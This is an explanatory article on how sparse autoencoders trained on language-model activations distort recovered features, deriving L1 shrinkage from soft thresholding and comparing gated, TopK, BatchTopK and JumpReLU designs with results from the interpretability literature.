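# How Sparse Autoencoders Distort the Features They Recover: Shrinkage, Hedging and Composed Latents

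## What is a sparse autoencoder trained to do, and what counts as a distortion?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity, or activations, of a larger network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early demonstration by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 parts. Researchers interpret these parts as concepts the model uses. But the SAE is trained only to minimise a loss on the activations, without labels for the concepts, so any concepts it finds are a by-product of that training.

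### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model has a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. The activation's individual coordinates are hard to interpret. For example, Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

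The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with a tiny network trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored extra features along overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference because an active feature also produces weak signals for the features it overlaps with. But rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear function can filter out the weak signals.

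A feature, then, is a concept that the studied model represents, and SAE research assumes that each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ in activation space. An activation is a weighted sum of these directions,

$$x = \sum_i c_i v_i + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset and most of the strengths $c_i$ are zero on any given input. At the token "Canada", for example, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, would expect a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and so on.

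Bricken and colleagues point out that the $c_i$ can be recovered from $x$ only because they are sparse. There are thousands of unknown $c_i$ and only 512 numbers in $x$, so many different sets of values fit the same $x$, and sparsity rules out most of them. An SAE also has to find the directions $v_i$.

### The equations and the loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its encoder and decoder are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

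The encoder turns the activation into a longer list of numbers $f(x)$, most of them zero. Each entry is a latent. (Older papers call these "features" too, which invites confusion between what the SAE contains and what the model contains.) The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's own direction, a column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The columns together form the dictionary, and their number is its width. Training minimises a loss of the form

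$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)),$$

averaged over a great many activations (8 billion of them in *Towards Monosemanticity*). The squared distance is the reconstruction error, or MSE. The function $S$ puts a price on activity among the latents, and $\lambda$ sets how high the price is. Some designs add a small auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped firing.

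Ideally $S$ would count the active latents. This count is called L0, and its average over inputs is the standard measure of how sparse an SAE is. But L0 does not change when an activation changes slightly, so it gives no gradient to train on. The original design therefore uses the L1 norm, $\lVert f\rVert_1 = \sum_i f_i$. If four latents have the values 3, 0, 0 and 0.5, L0 is 2 and L1 is 3.5. Halving the two active values reduces L1 to 1.75 but leaves L0 at 2.

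That difference also makes it possible to lower the L1 penalty without making anything sparser. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains how. Dividing a latent's encoder weights and bias by ten and multiplying its decoder direction by ten leaves the reconstruction and the set of active latents unchanged, but cuts the latent's contribution to the penalty by nine tenths. Repeating this rescaling would shrink the penalty toward zero. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every decoder direction at unit length. A later fix weights each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction, so rescaling no longer lowers the penalty.

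### The designs

The encoder computes $z = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$ before applying $\sigma$. The main designs differ in what they do to $z$ and in what, if anything, they penalize.

- The ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero, $f_i = \max(0, z_i)$, and pays the L1 penalty.
- A gated SAE computes whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires, and applies the penalty only to the firing part.
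- A TopK SAE, the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, scaled up at OpenAI, uses $f = \text{TopK}(z)$, which keeps the $k$ largest values and zeroes the rest. Its loss has no sparsity penalty at all.
- BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ inputs, so $k$ is only an average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, saw it use a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.
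- JumpReLU uses $f_i = z_i\,H(z_i - \theta_i)$, where $H$ is 1 for positive arguments and 0 for negative ones, and $\theta_i$ is a learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass through unchanged, and the penalty is $\lambda\lVert f\rVert_0$, the count itself.
- A matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this $k$ times on what remains.

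Matryoshka training changes the reconstruction target and works on top of several of these. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, choose a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last being the full width, and require the first $m$ latents to reconstruct the input on their own at every size:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \left( \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f_{1:m}) \right).$$

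The $S$ term drops out with TopK or BatchTopK. The early latents take part in every reconstruction, which pushes them towards general concepts and leaves specific ones to the later latents.

### How features depend on one another

Concepts in real text do not occur independently. Two features are correlated when the presence of one makes the other more likely, $P(B \mid A) > P(B \mid \neg A)$. For example, passages that mention rain mention umbrellas more often than other passages do. For anti-correlated features the inequality is reversed, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of Harry Potter and French poetry. In a hierarchy, the child feature never occurs without its parent, so $P(\text{child} \mid \neg\text{parent}) = 0$. For example, "golden retriever" is a child of "dog", which is a child of "animal".

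In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) created hierarchy, correlation and anti-correlation between two features, A and B, by changing how often B fires with and without A. In the first two cases, B fires on 20% of the inputs that contain A. The pair is a hierarchy if B never fires without A, and merely correlated if B also fires on 10% of the remaining inputs. The features are anti-correlated if B fires on 10% of the inputs with A and 20% of those without it. Chanin et al. expect nearly every feature in a language model to have some correlation with other features.

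The loss measures only how far the reconstruction is from the input and how active the latents are. It has no term for features. Gao and colleagues mention the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by packing latents densely through the space, but its dictionary would have no structure worth interpreting.

### Why known features are necessary

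No one has a list of a language model's features to check an SAE's dictionary against, so researchers use substitute scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that random baselines were competitive with fully trained SAEs on four evaluation metrics. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for SAEs with parts frozen at, or held close to, their random starting values. On automated interpretability, which tests how well a written description predicts when a latent fires, these controls scored 0.87 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90. On sparse probing with a single latent, which tests whether that latent can classify a labelled concept, the controls scored 0.69 and fully trained SAEs scored 0.72. A good score on a real model is therefore weak evidence that the SAE found the model's features.

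So researchers use synthetic data whose true features they know. They choose the feature directions, draw at random which features fire on each sample and how strongly, add the active features together, and train an SAE on the sums alone. The smallest example in *Sparse but Wrong* has five features in 20 dimensions. Each fires 40% of the time, so two are active on average, and this average is the true L0. Because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso know the directions, they can construct a ground-truth SAE, whose encoder and decoder consist of exactly those directions, and compare a trained SAE with it.

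In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scale the recipe up to 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per sample. Of these, 10,880 sit in hierarchies where siblings are mutually exclusive, as "dog" and "bird" are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this synthetic model to test other benchmarks, on the grounds that an SAE's true quality can be computed only with synthetic models. One of its metrics pairs decoder directions with feature directions one to one and averages their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).

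Models trained on board games are the closest to an exception, because the state of the board supplies a list of properties the model ought to represent. According to Shi and colleagues, the best chess dictionaries scored 0.48 on a test of how well single latents pick out board properties, while classifiers trained directly on the activations scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed something. But the list is incomplete, so a latent that matches nothing on it could be either a mixture of features or a feature nobody thought of.

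Knowing the features also lets us distinguish a distortion from a failed training run. Suppose an SAE learns the wrong latents. If the ground-truth SAE would have a lower loss under the same constraints, training got stuck, and a better optimiser might help. If the ground-truth SAE would have a higher loss, the objective itself favours the wrong latents, and further training will not recover the correct ones. The term "distortion" is best kept for the second case.

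### Where the distortions come from

Shrinkage comes from a penalty on the size of a latent's activation. Under an L1 penalty, even when a latent fires on the right inputs and points in the right direction, the training loss is lower if its activation is slightly too small.

Hedging comes from a shortage of capacity. In the simplest experiment of Chanin and colleagues, the data contain a parent feature and a child feature, and the SAE has a single latent. Ideally, the latent would represent only the parent, but it learns mostly the parent with some of the child mixed in, because reconstructing both features imperfectly gives a lower squared error than reconstructing one perfectly. Raising the L1 penalty did not remove this mixture, although a high enough penalty did when the features had a weak positive correlation instead. So the reconstruction error, rather than the sparsity penalty, causes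 hedging when there are too few latents. *Sparse but Wrong* finds similar mixing in dictionaries that have enough latents but are allowed to activate too few at a time, and the squared error again causes it.

Composed latents arise when training penalises or limits the number of active latents. An SAE can represent a red triangle with a latent for "red" and a latent for "triangle", or with one latent for "red triangle". The reconstruction can be equally good either way, but the second option uses one active latent instead of two. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues note that this pressure exists even when colour and shape vary independently. In absorption, a closely related distortion, a latent for words beginning with E might not activate on "Elephant" because a latent for that word already includes the "begins with E" direction.

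### Are there true features at all?

Calling any of these a distortion assumes there are true features to compare against. Synthetic data has them because researchers specify the features when they generate it. The main dispute behind this line of research is whether a trained language model has "true features" in the same sense.

Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* separates two claims. The weak claim is that networks represent many concepts as directions, which Smith considers well supported. The strong claim is that such directions account for essentially everything in the model. Smith called this claim much more speculative, and finding many linear features does little to establish it. Smith later thought the essay should have been more confident that the strong claim is wrong.

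The researchers who introduced these methods were also cautious about what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not firmly commit to any of them. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, and said that the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed idea.

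Some later evidence counts against the idea that a model has a unique list of features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which a second SAE, trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, explained about 55% of their variance using roughly four active latents per direction. This result is equally consistent with many latents being composed and with there being no privileged level at which to stop decomposing. Other researchers found that some models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which no single direction can capture. That evidence is also open to dispute, because compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features can produce a similar circle.

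Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasonably treat synthetic data as a lower bound. If an SAE fails when the features are directions by construction, it is very unlikely to succeed on a real model, where they may not be. This argument is strong for failures that follow from the loss alone, but weaker for the size of those failures, which depends on how much correlation and hierarchy the designers put into the data. Nobody knows the right amounts for a language model.

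The dispute also matters more for some distortions than for others. Shrinkage can be tested on a real model without a list of its features, by checking whether reconstructions are systematically too small. Hedging is harder to test for, though Chanin and colleagues look for it in language models by adding latents to an SAE and measuring whether the old directions shift along the new ones. The dispute matters most for composed latents. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics writing. They suspected that the L1 penalty might be responsible, but they also thought the model itself might well use such combined units, because a dedicated direction allows sharper predictions about the next word than adding a "the" direction to a physics direction would. If it does, the latent for "the" in physics is a correct finding, and a dictionary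 that split it in two would misdescribe the model.

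## Why does an L1 penalty make activations too small?

Shrinkage already appears in the smallest possible SAE, with one latent and one feature, so it can be derived in a few lines.

### One latent

Suppose a single feature is active with strength $x$, and the latent's decoder direction already matches the feature's direction. The only thing left to choose is the latent's activation $f$, which cannot be negative. The loss is

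$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda f.$$

Its slope in $f$ is $-2(x - f) + \lambda$, which equals zero at $f = x - \lambda/2$. If $x$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$, the slope is positive for every allowed $f$, so the best choice is $f = 0$. Together,

$$f^* = \max(0,\; x - \lambda/2),$$

a function that statisticians call soft thresholding.

With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, a feature of strength 0.15 gets 0.05, and a feature of strength 0.08 gets 0. Weaker features lose a larger share of their strength because the penalty lowers both nonzero activations by the same 0.1, which is a tenth of the first feature's strength and two thirds of the second's.

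The loss is lowest at an activation below the correct one because the squared error is flat around the correct value. Lowering $f$ from 1 to 0.99 adds 0.0001 to the error and subtracts 0.002 from the penalty. Further reductions keep lowering the loss until $f$ reaches 0.9, where the total is 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct activation. The feature's frequency doesn't move this minimum, because if the feature fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs, $p$ multiplies both terms. The decoder can't compensate for the smaller activation because its directions have unit length.

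A ReLU encoder can produce these shrunken activations exactly on every input by aligning its weights with the feature and setting its bias to $-\lambda/2$. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows more generally that the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK activation functions each return the exact minimiser of a squared distance plus a different sparsity penalty. The constant subtraction comes from the L1 penalty. When many latents overlap, an encoder that applies one of these functions just once only approximates the best sparse activations.

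### Two latents with overlapping directions

Real activations contain several features at once, and their directions overlap. Let two latents be active, with unit directions whose cosine is $c$, and write $e_1 = x_1 - f_1$ and $e_2 = x_2 - f_2$ for the amounts by which their activations fall short. The loss becomes

$$e_1^2 + e_2^2 + 2c\,e_1 e_2 + \lambda(x_1 - e_1 + x_2 - e_2).$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $2e_1 + 2c\,e_2 = \lambda$ and $2e_2 + 2c\,e_1 = \lambda$, and therefore

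$$e_1 = e_2 = \frac{\lambda}{2(1 + c)},$$

provided both strengths are larger than this.

For perpendicular directions, this equals the earlier $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and a cosine of 0.5, each latent loses about 0.067 instead of 0.1, because the two shortfalls point partly the same way and add up to a larger error. With a cosine of $-0.5$, the shortfalls partly cancel, so shrinking adds less error and each latent loses 0.2. At $-0.9$ each latent loses 1.0, which reduces two features of strength 1 to zero.

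Small shortfalls also add up across latents. When $k$ perpendicular latents are active, shrinkage alone contributes $k\lambda^2/4$ to the squared error, which is 0.5 for fifty latents at $\lambda = 0.2$.

### From the Lasso to "feature suppression"

The formula is much older than SAEs. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed fitting a linear model while capping the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which has the same effect as an L1 penalty. Lasso stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", so shrinkage was part of the design. When an SAE's dictionary is fixed, finding the activations that minimize the loss on an input is a Lasso problem, with the decoder directions as predictors and the latents' activations as coefficients.

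For perpendicular predictors, Tibshirani derived the same soft threshold and noted that Donoho and Johnstone had already used it on wavelets. With two predictors and positive coefficients, the Lasso shrinks both coefficients by the same amount even if the predictors are correlated, as in the two-latent case above. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, instead multiplies every coefficient by a common factor when the predictors are perpendicular, so it never sets one to exactly zero. Lecture slides from ETH Zurich give the Lasso's threshold as $\lambda/2$ under the scaling used here and state that the Lasso is biased, unlike ordinary least squares.

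Tibshirani showed the effect on real measurements by predicting a blood marker for prostate cancer from eight clinical variables. The Lasso and a search for the best subset of variables kept the same three, so their coefficients are easy to compare. Subset selection gave 0.65 for cancer volume, 0.28 for seminal vesicle invasion and 0.25 for prostate weight, while the Lasso gave 0.56, 0.16 and 0.10. The smallest coefficient shrank by 60% and the largest by 14%.

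Tibshirani accepted this bias because shrunken coefficients vary less from one noisy sample to the next and can predict better overall. This justification is weaker for an SAE, because people read its activations as measurements of how strongly a concept is present.

Gao and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with pointing out that SAEs inherit the problem. Wright and Sharkey called it "feature suppression" and derived it from a toy case with a single on-or-off feature, whose activation shrinks by the same constant amount. They then trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small open language model. The reconstructions averaged 84% to 89% of the length of the original activations in the first five layers and more than 99% in the last.

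Their fix was to continue training without the sparsity penalty. They gave each latent a scaling factor, froze the encoder so that the same latents would fire on the same inputs, and trained the scaling factors and the decoder. When they trained the encoder as well, many more latents became active. Reconstruction error fell by about 9%. Putting an SAE's output back into the language model makes the model's text predictions worse, and the fine-tuning removed 24% of that damage, measured by perplexity. Training little more than the scaling factors reduced reconstruction error by 6% and removed 16% of the damage. The rest of the gain came from training the decoder directions, which suggests that they were slightly off too.

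The toy case predicts that suppression does not depend on how often a feature fires, but fine-tuning scaled up the frequently firing latents the most, with a correlation of 0.79 between the scaling factor and the logarithm of frequency. This may be because a rare latent's activations include a larger share of false alarms caused by interference from other features. Scaling the latent up would amplify those too, so fine-tuning would leave it small. The toy case correctly predicted that weaker latents would need larger scaling factors.

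### Why short reconstructions are weak evidence

Comparing lengths, as Wright and Sharkey did, is simple but can mislead. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a better measure, the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$. Multiply all of an SAE's reconstructions by one common factor, and choose the factor that makes the squared error smallest. If the best factor is greater than 1, the reconstructions were too small. $\gamma$ is the reciprocal of that factor:

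$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{x}/\gamma' - x \rVert_2^2\right] = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{x} \cdot x\right]}.$$

An unbiased SAE has $\gamma = 1$, and shrinkage pushes $\gamma$ below 1. In the one-latent example, where a strength of 1 became 0.9, $\gamma$ is $0.81/0.9 = 0.9$.

The trouble with lengths becomes clear from the case $\gamma = 1$. There $\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x]$ equals $\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert^2$, and expanding the squared error gives

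$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

So even an SAE with no shrinkage produces reconstructions that are too short on average, unless it reconstructs perfectly. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features with strengths 1 and 0.5, and the SAE has a latent only for the first and recovers its strength exactly. The reconstruction has 89% of the activation's length, but $\gamma$ is 1 because scaling the reconstruction up would overstate the first feature without adding any of the second.

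None of the ratios in the first five layers of Pythia-70m is higher than that 89%, so missing features alone could in principle explain them. The fine-tuning is better evidence of shrinkage. It raised the ratios to between 92% and 98% and lowered the error without changing which latents fired, so a good part of the shortfall was shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that $\gamma$ was below 1 for L1 SAEs on both a one-layer language model and the larger Pythia-2.8B. On the one-layer model, $\gamma$ fell further as they raised $\lambda$, as the formula predicts.

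### Refitting the sizes

Gao and colleagues used a more direct test. They ran the encoder, recorded which latents were active on each input, and froze that set along with the decoder. Then they searched for the non-negative activations of those latents that minimised the squared error. Statisticians have long used similar refits after a Lasso, such as the relaxed Lasso.

In the example with $\lambda = 0.2$, refitting would restore 0.9 to 1 and 0.05 to 0.15, but the feature of strength 0.08 would stay at zero because its latent never fired. Unlike $\gamma$, the test adjusts each latent separately on each input, so it can detect heavy shrinkage in weak latents even when that shrinkage barely affects the overall length.

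An L1 penalty pushes all activations down, whereas the errors of an imperfect encoder should go both ways. Refitting the activations can correct both kinds of error, but if the penalty has shrunk them, refitting should raise them on average. Gao and colleagues found this rise in L1 SAEs but not in TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty, although refitting reduced the reconstruction error of both.

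In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), Bal repeated the test on a toy model with known features. The model is a small network trained to compress 32 features into eight dimensions and reconstruct them. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The training loss weights some features more than others, and the network represented the 22 most important and dropped the other ten. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations and compared an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE at nearly the same sparsity on 5,000 held-out activations.

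| | L1 SAE ($\lambda = 0.1$) | TopK SAE ($k = 4$) |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per input | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Fall in squared error after refitting | 91.2% | 64.8% |
| Change in mean size of active latents | +22.5% | −0.05% |

Refitting removed 91% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction error and raised its activations by nearly a quarter, so the original activations were roughly 18% too small. The TopK column is the control. Refitting also removed almost two thirds of the TopK SAE's error, although that SAE had no shrinkage to correct, so a large drop in error is weak evidence of shrinkage by itself. The two SAEs differ clearly in the last row, because refitting raised some TopK activations and lowered others by amounts that cancelled out.

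The 91% also comes from a toy model, where the refit can adjust four activations in an eight-dimensional space. That gives it much more freedom than adjusting a few dozen would in a language model with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The figure also describes the L1 SAE's own error, not its gap to the TopK SAE. On language models, Gao and colleagues found that refitting closed only part of that gap.

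Bal warns that shrinkage can mislead anyone who ranks features by activation size, sets an alarm threshold on a latent or compares activation strengths across inputs. Comparing the same concept in two models is similarly risky if their SAEs shrink activations by different amounts.

### What rescaling cannot repair

The simplest remedy is to multiply every activation by $1/\gamma$ after training. Suppose features of strength 1 and 0.15 fire equally often and separately, and the penalty subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving activations of 0.9 and 0.05. Then $\gamma$ is about 0.895, and dividing by it gives 1.005 and 0.056. The SAE now has $\gamma = 1$, so by this measure the bias is gone. But the weak feature still has little more than a third of its true strength, and the strong one is slightly too large, because multiplying both by the same factor can't add 0.1 back to each.

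Giving each latent its own scale and shift works better, since adding 0.1 back to every nonzero activation restores both features. It still doesn't recover the feature of strength 0.08, because that feature's latent is off.

Shrinkage can also switch on latents that should be off. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (2015) traces many of the Lasso's wrong selections to "shrinkage to noise". When the penalty shrinks the correct coefficients, the part of the signal they leave unexplained acts like noise, and the Lasso selects irrelevant predictors that correlate with it. The result assumes randomly generated predictors, whereas an SAE's dictionary is learned. The effect also disappears when the true predictors are few enough relative to the data, so it may be mild in very sparse SAEs. Where it does occur, scaling up all the activations to correct for shrinkage also enlarges the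 false ones.

The L1 penalty also distorts the decoder directions. If an SAE has two latents with the correct, perpendicular directions, both features fire at strength 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2, each activation settles at 0.9, leaving an error of 0.1 along each feature. The gradient for a decoder direction is proportional to the latent's activation times this error, so training turns the second latent's direction towards the first feature. Turning it by a small angle $\varepsilon$ lowers the loss on these inputs by about $0.18\,\varepsilon$. The same turn raises the loss only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$ when the second feature fires alone, and changes nothing when the first fires alone. So as long as the two features sometimes fire together, a slightly wrong direction has a lower loss than the correct one, even with ideal activations and a latent for every feature. Rescaling the activations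 afterwards does not correct the direction.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, likewise distinguishes recovering the true dictionary from correcting activation sizes. Bal's results support the distinction. At about four active latents per input, the TopK dictionaries contained a close match (a cosine of at least 0.90) for all 22 represented features in every training run, while the L1 dictionaries contained one for 77% of them on average. The refit doesn't change the decoder, so the L1 average stays at 77%.

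Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried correcting the shrinkage in an L1 SAE trained on their one-layer language model. They froze its encoder and decoder directions and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to a gated SAE. They attribute the rest to better directions in the gated SAE's encoder and decoder. The encoder seems to matter more, because when they discarded the encoders and used a greedy search algorithm to choose latents from each trained dictionary, the best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best L1 one.

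In the same experiment, L1 dictionaries trained with a weaker penalty often beat those trained with a stronger one, even when the search could use only ten latents. This would be consistent with a larger $\lambda$ distorting the directions more, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that the many barely active latents in L1 SAEs may have skewed the comparison. In Bal's toy model, by contrast, the share of features with a close match rose from 15% to 77% as the penalty increased. A stronger penalty also makes an SAE sparser, and in this model the benefit of sparsity evidently outweighed any harm to the directions.

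Refitting during training can also stop the dictionary learning from shrunken activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the encoder with an iterative algorithm that still uses an L1 penalty to choose the active latents. It then refits their sizes without the penalty before updating the decoder.

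## Do gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs remove the shrinkage?

An L1 penalty falls whenever an activation gets smaller. A penalty on the number of active latents falls only when a latent switches off. In the one-latent case, the loss becomes

$$(x - f)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[f > 0],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it isn't. The penalty is the same for every positive $f$, so the best positive value is $f = x$, with a total loss of $\lambda$. Switching the latent off gives a loss of $x^2$ instead. The latent should therefore fire at full strength when $x > \sqrt{\lambda}$ and stay off otherwise, a rule that statisticians call hard thresholding.

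With $\lambda = 0.01$ the threshold is 0.1, the same as for the L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.2$. Features of strength 1, 0.15 and 0.08 now get activations of 1, 0.15 and 0, where the L1 penalty gave 0.9, 0.05 and 0. Lowering the first activation from 1 to 0.99 still adds 0.0001 to the squared error, but it no longer reduces the penalty. Switching off the second latent would reduce the penalty by 0.01 but add 0.0225 to the squared error. If the three features occur together, capping the count with TopK at $k = 2$ produces the same three activations.

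### Why a threshold is necessary

Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain in the JumpReLU paper why deleting the L1 penalty from a ReLU SAE would not be enough to remove the shrinkage, even if something else kept the SAE sparse. Because directions overlap, a latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive when its feature is absent. Suppose this interference reaches 0.1. A ReLU lets it through, and the only way to set it to zero is to lower the latent's bias by 0.1, which also takes 0.1 off every correct activation. A threshold at 0.1 sets the interference to zero and leaves larger values unchanged.

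Gao and colleagues found a related effect in trained SAEs. Training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and adding a threshold or a TopK step afterwards sometimes worked better than using a stronger penalty to reach the same sparsity.

These designs are difficult to train because whether a latent fires is a yes-or-no decision, which has no useful gradient. They differ mainly in how they get around this.

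### Gated SAEs

A gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent from one encoder direction $w_i$:

$$\pi_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i^{\text{gate}}, \qquad m_i = e^{r_i}\, w_i \cdot x + b_i^{\text{mag}},$$

with $x$ measured from the decoder's bias. If $\pi_i$ is positive, the latent fires with activation $\text{ReLU}(m_i)$. Otherwise it stays off. The design adds only two parameters per latent, the scale $r_i$ and a second bias. The loss has three terms:

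$$\lVert x - \hat{x}(f) \rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i) \;+\; \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi)) \rVert_2^2.$$

The first loss term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the gate values $\pi_i$ alone, and by itself it would close every gate. The third, the auxiliary loss, prevents this by penalizing the error when the positive gate values are used as activations to reconstruct the input. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gates without changing the dictionary.

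The last two terms together are the loss of an L1 SAE with a fixed decoder, so the gate values still shrink as before, to 0.9 and 0.05 for features of strength 1 and 0.15. But only the sign of a gate value affects the output, and the other path can still output the full strengths of 1 and 0.15.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$ of about 1 for gated SAEs on their one-layer model and Pythia-2.8B, where L1 SAEs had fallen below 1. When they let the auxiliary loss train the decoder, reconstructions got worse, as expected if an L1 penalty also distorts the decoder directions.

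The extra reconstruction raises the compute for a training step by 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents. On the one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B, gated SAEs still gave a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same reconstruction quality. The researchers concede that pruning the L1 SAEs' many barely active latents after training might close part of the gap. Human raters found gated and L1 latents about equally interpretable. According to *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the gated design has become a common baseline.

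### TopK and BatchTopK

In TopK training, the $k$ selected latents receive ordinary gradients from the reconstruction error, and the rest receive none. A selected latent's size affects only the reconstruction error, so nothing shrinks it. This is consistent with the refitting tests.

On GPT-2 small, with 131,072 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK damaged the language model's predictions less than the other designs they tried at the same sparsity, including gated SAEs, although TopK and gated SAEs had comparable reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues also trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. This is a large loss for an SAE without shrinkage, so SAEs evidently have a lot of error from other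 sources.

A drawback of TopK is that it uses the same number of latents for every input. If $k = 3$, the SAE must activate two extra latents for an input with one active feature and drop two features from an input with five. (Fewer than $k$ latents activate if too few pre-activations are positive, but Gao and colleagues found that this almost never happens at reasonable values of $k$.) TopK SAEs also overfit to their $k$. Using slightly more latents after training improves the reconstruction, but using many more makes it substantially worse. Training on two values of $k$ at once mostly fixes this, but slightly reduces quality at the original $k$.

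BatchTopK shares the budget across the batch, so one of the same two inputs could use one latent and the other five. *Priors in Time* (2025) compares the two designs by treating both as if they penalized the number of active latents. TopK in effect sets a separate $\lambda$ for each input, at whatever level leaves $k$ latents active, while BatchTopK sets one $\lambda$ for the whole batch.

With pooling, whether a latent fires on one input depends on the other inputs in the batch, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold after training. They take the smallest activation kept in each of several batches, average these values, and use the average as the threshold for every latent. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is still the standard procedure.

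### JumpReLU

On any single input, moving one latent's threshold $\theta_i$ a little almost never changes the loss, because the latent's pre-activation $z_i$ is rarely close enough to cross it. So the gradient is zero. But the average loss over all inputs does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its slope:

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

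Here $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on inputs that were just above it. For each of those inputs, the sparsity penalty falls by $\lambda$ and the reconstruction error rises by $\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid z_i = \theta_i]$ on average. The threshold settles where these two amounts are equal.

A batch contains almost no pre-activations exactly at the threshold, so training averages over those in a narrow window around it. In the experiments the window was 0.001 wide, on activations scaled to a mean square of 1. Narrowing the window makes the estimate noisier, while widening it adds bias. Rajamanoharan later commented that a window can be too wide for some latents but not others, and that adapting the width during training would need a reliable method.

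The count penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder directions, the biases and the decoder learn from the reconstruction error alone, so no term in the loss favours smaller activations.

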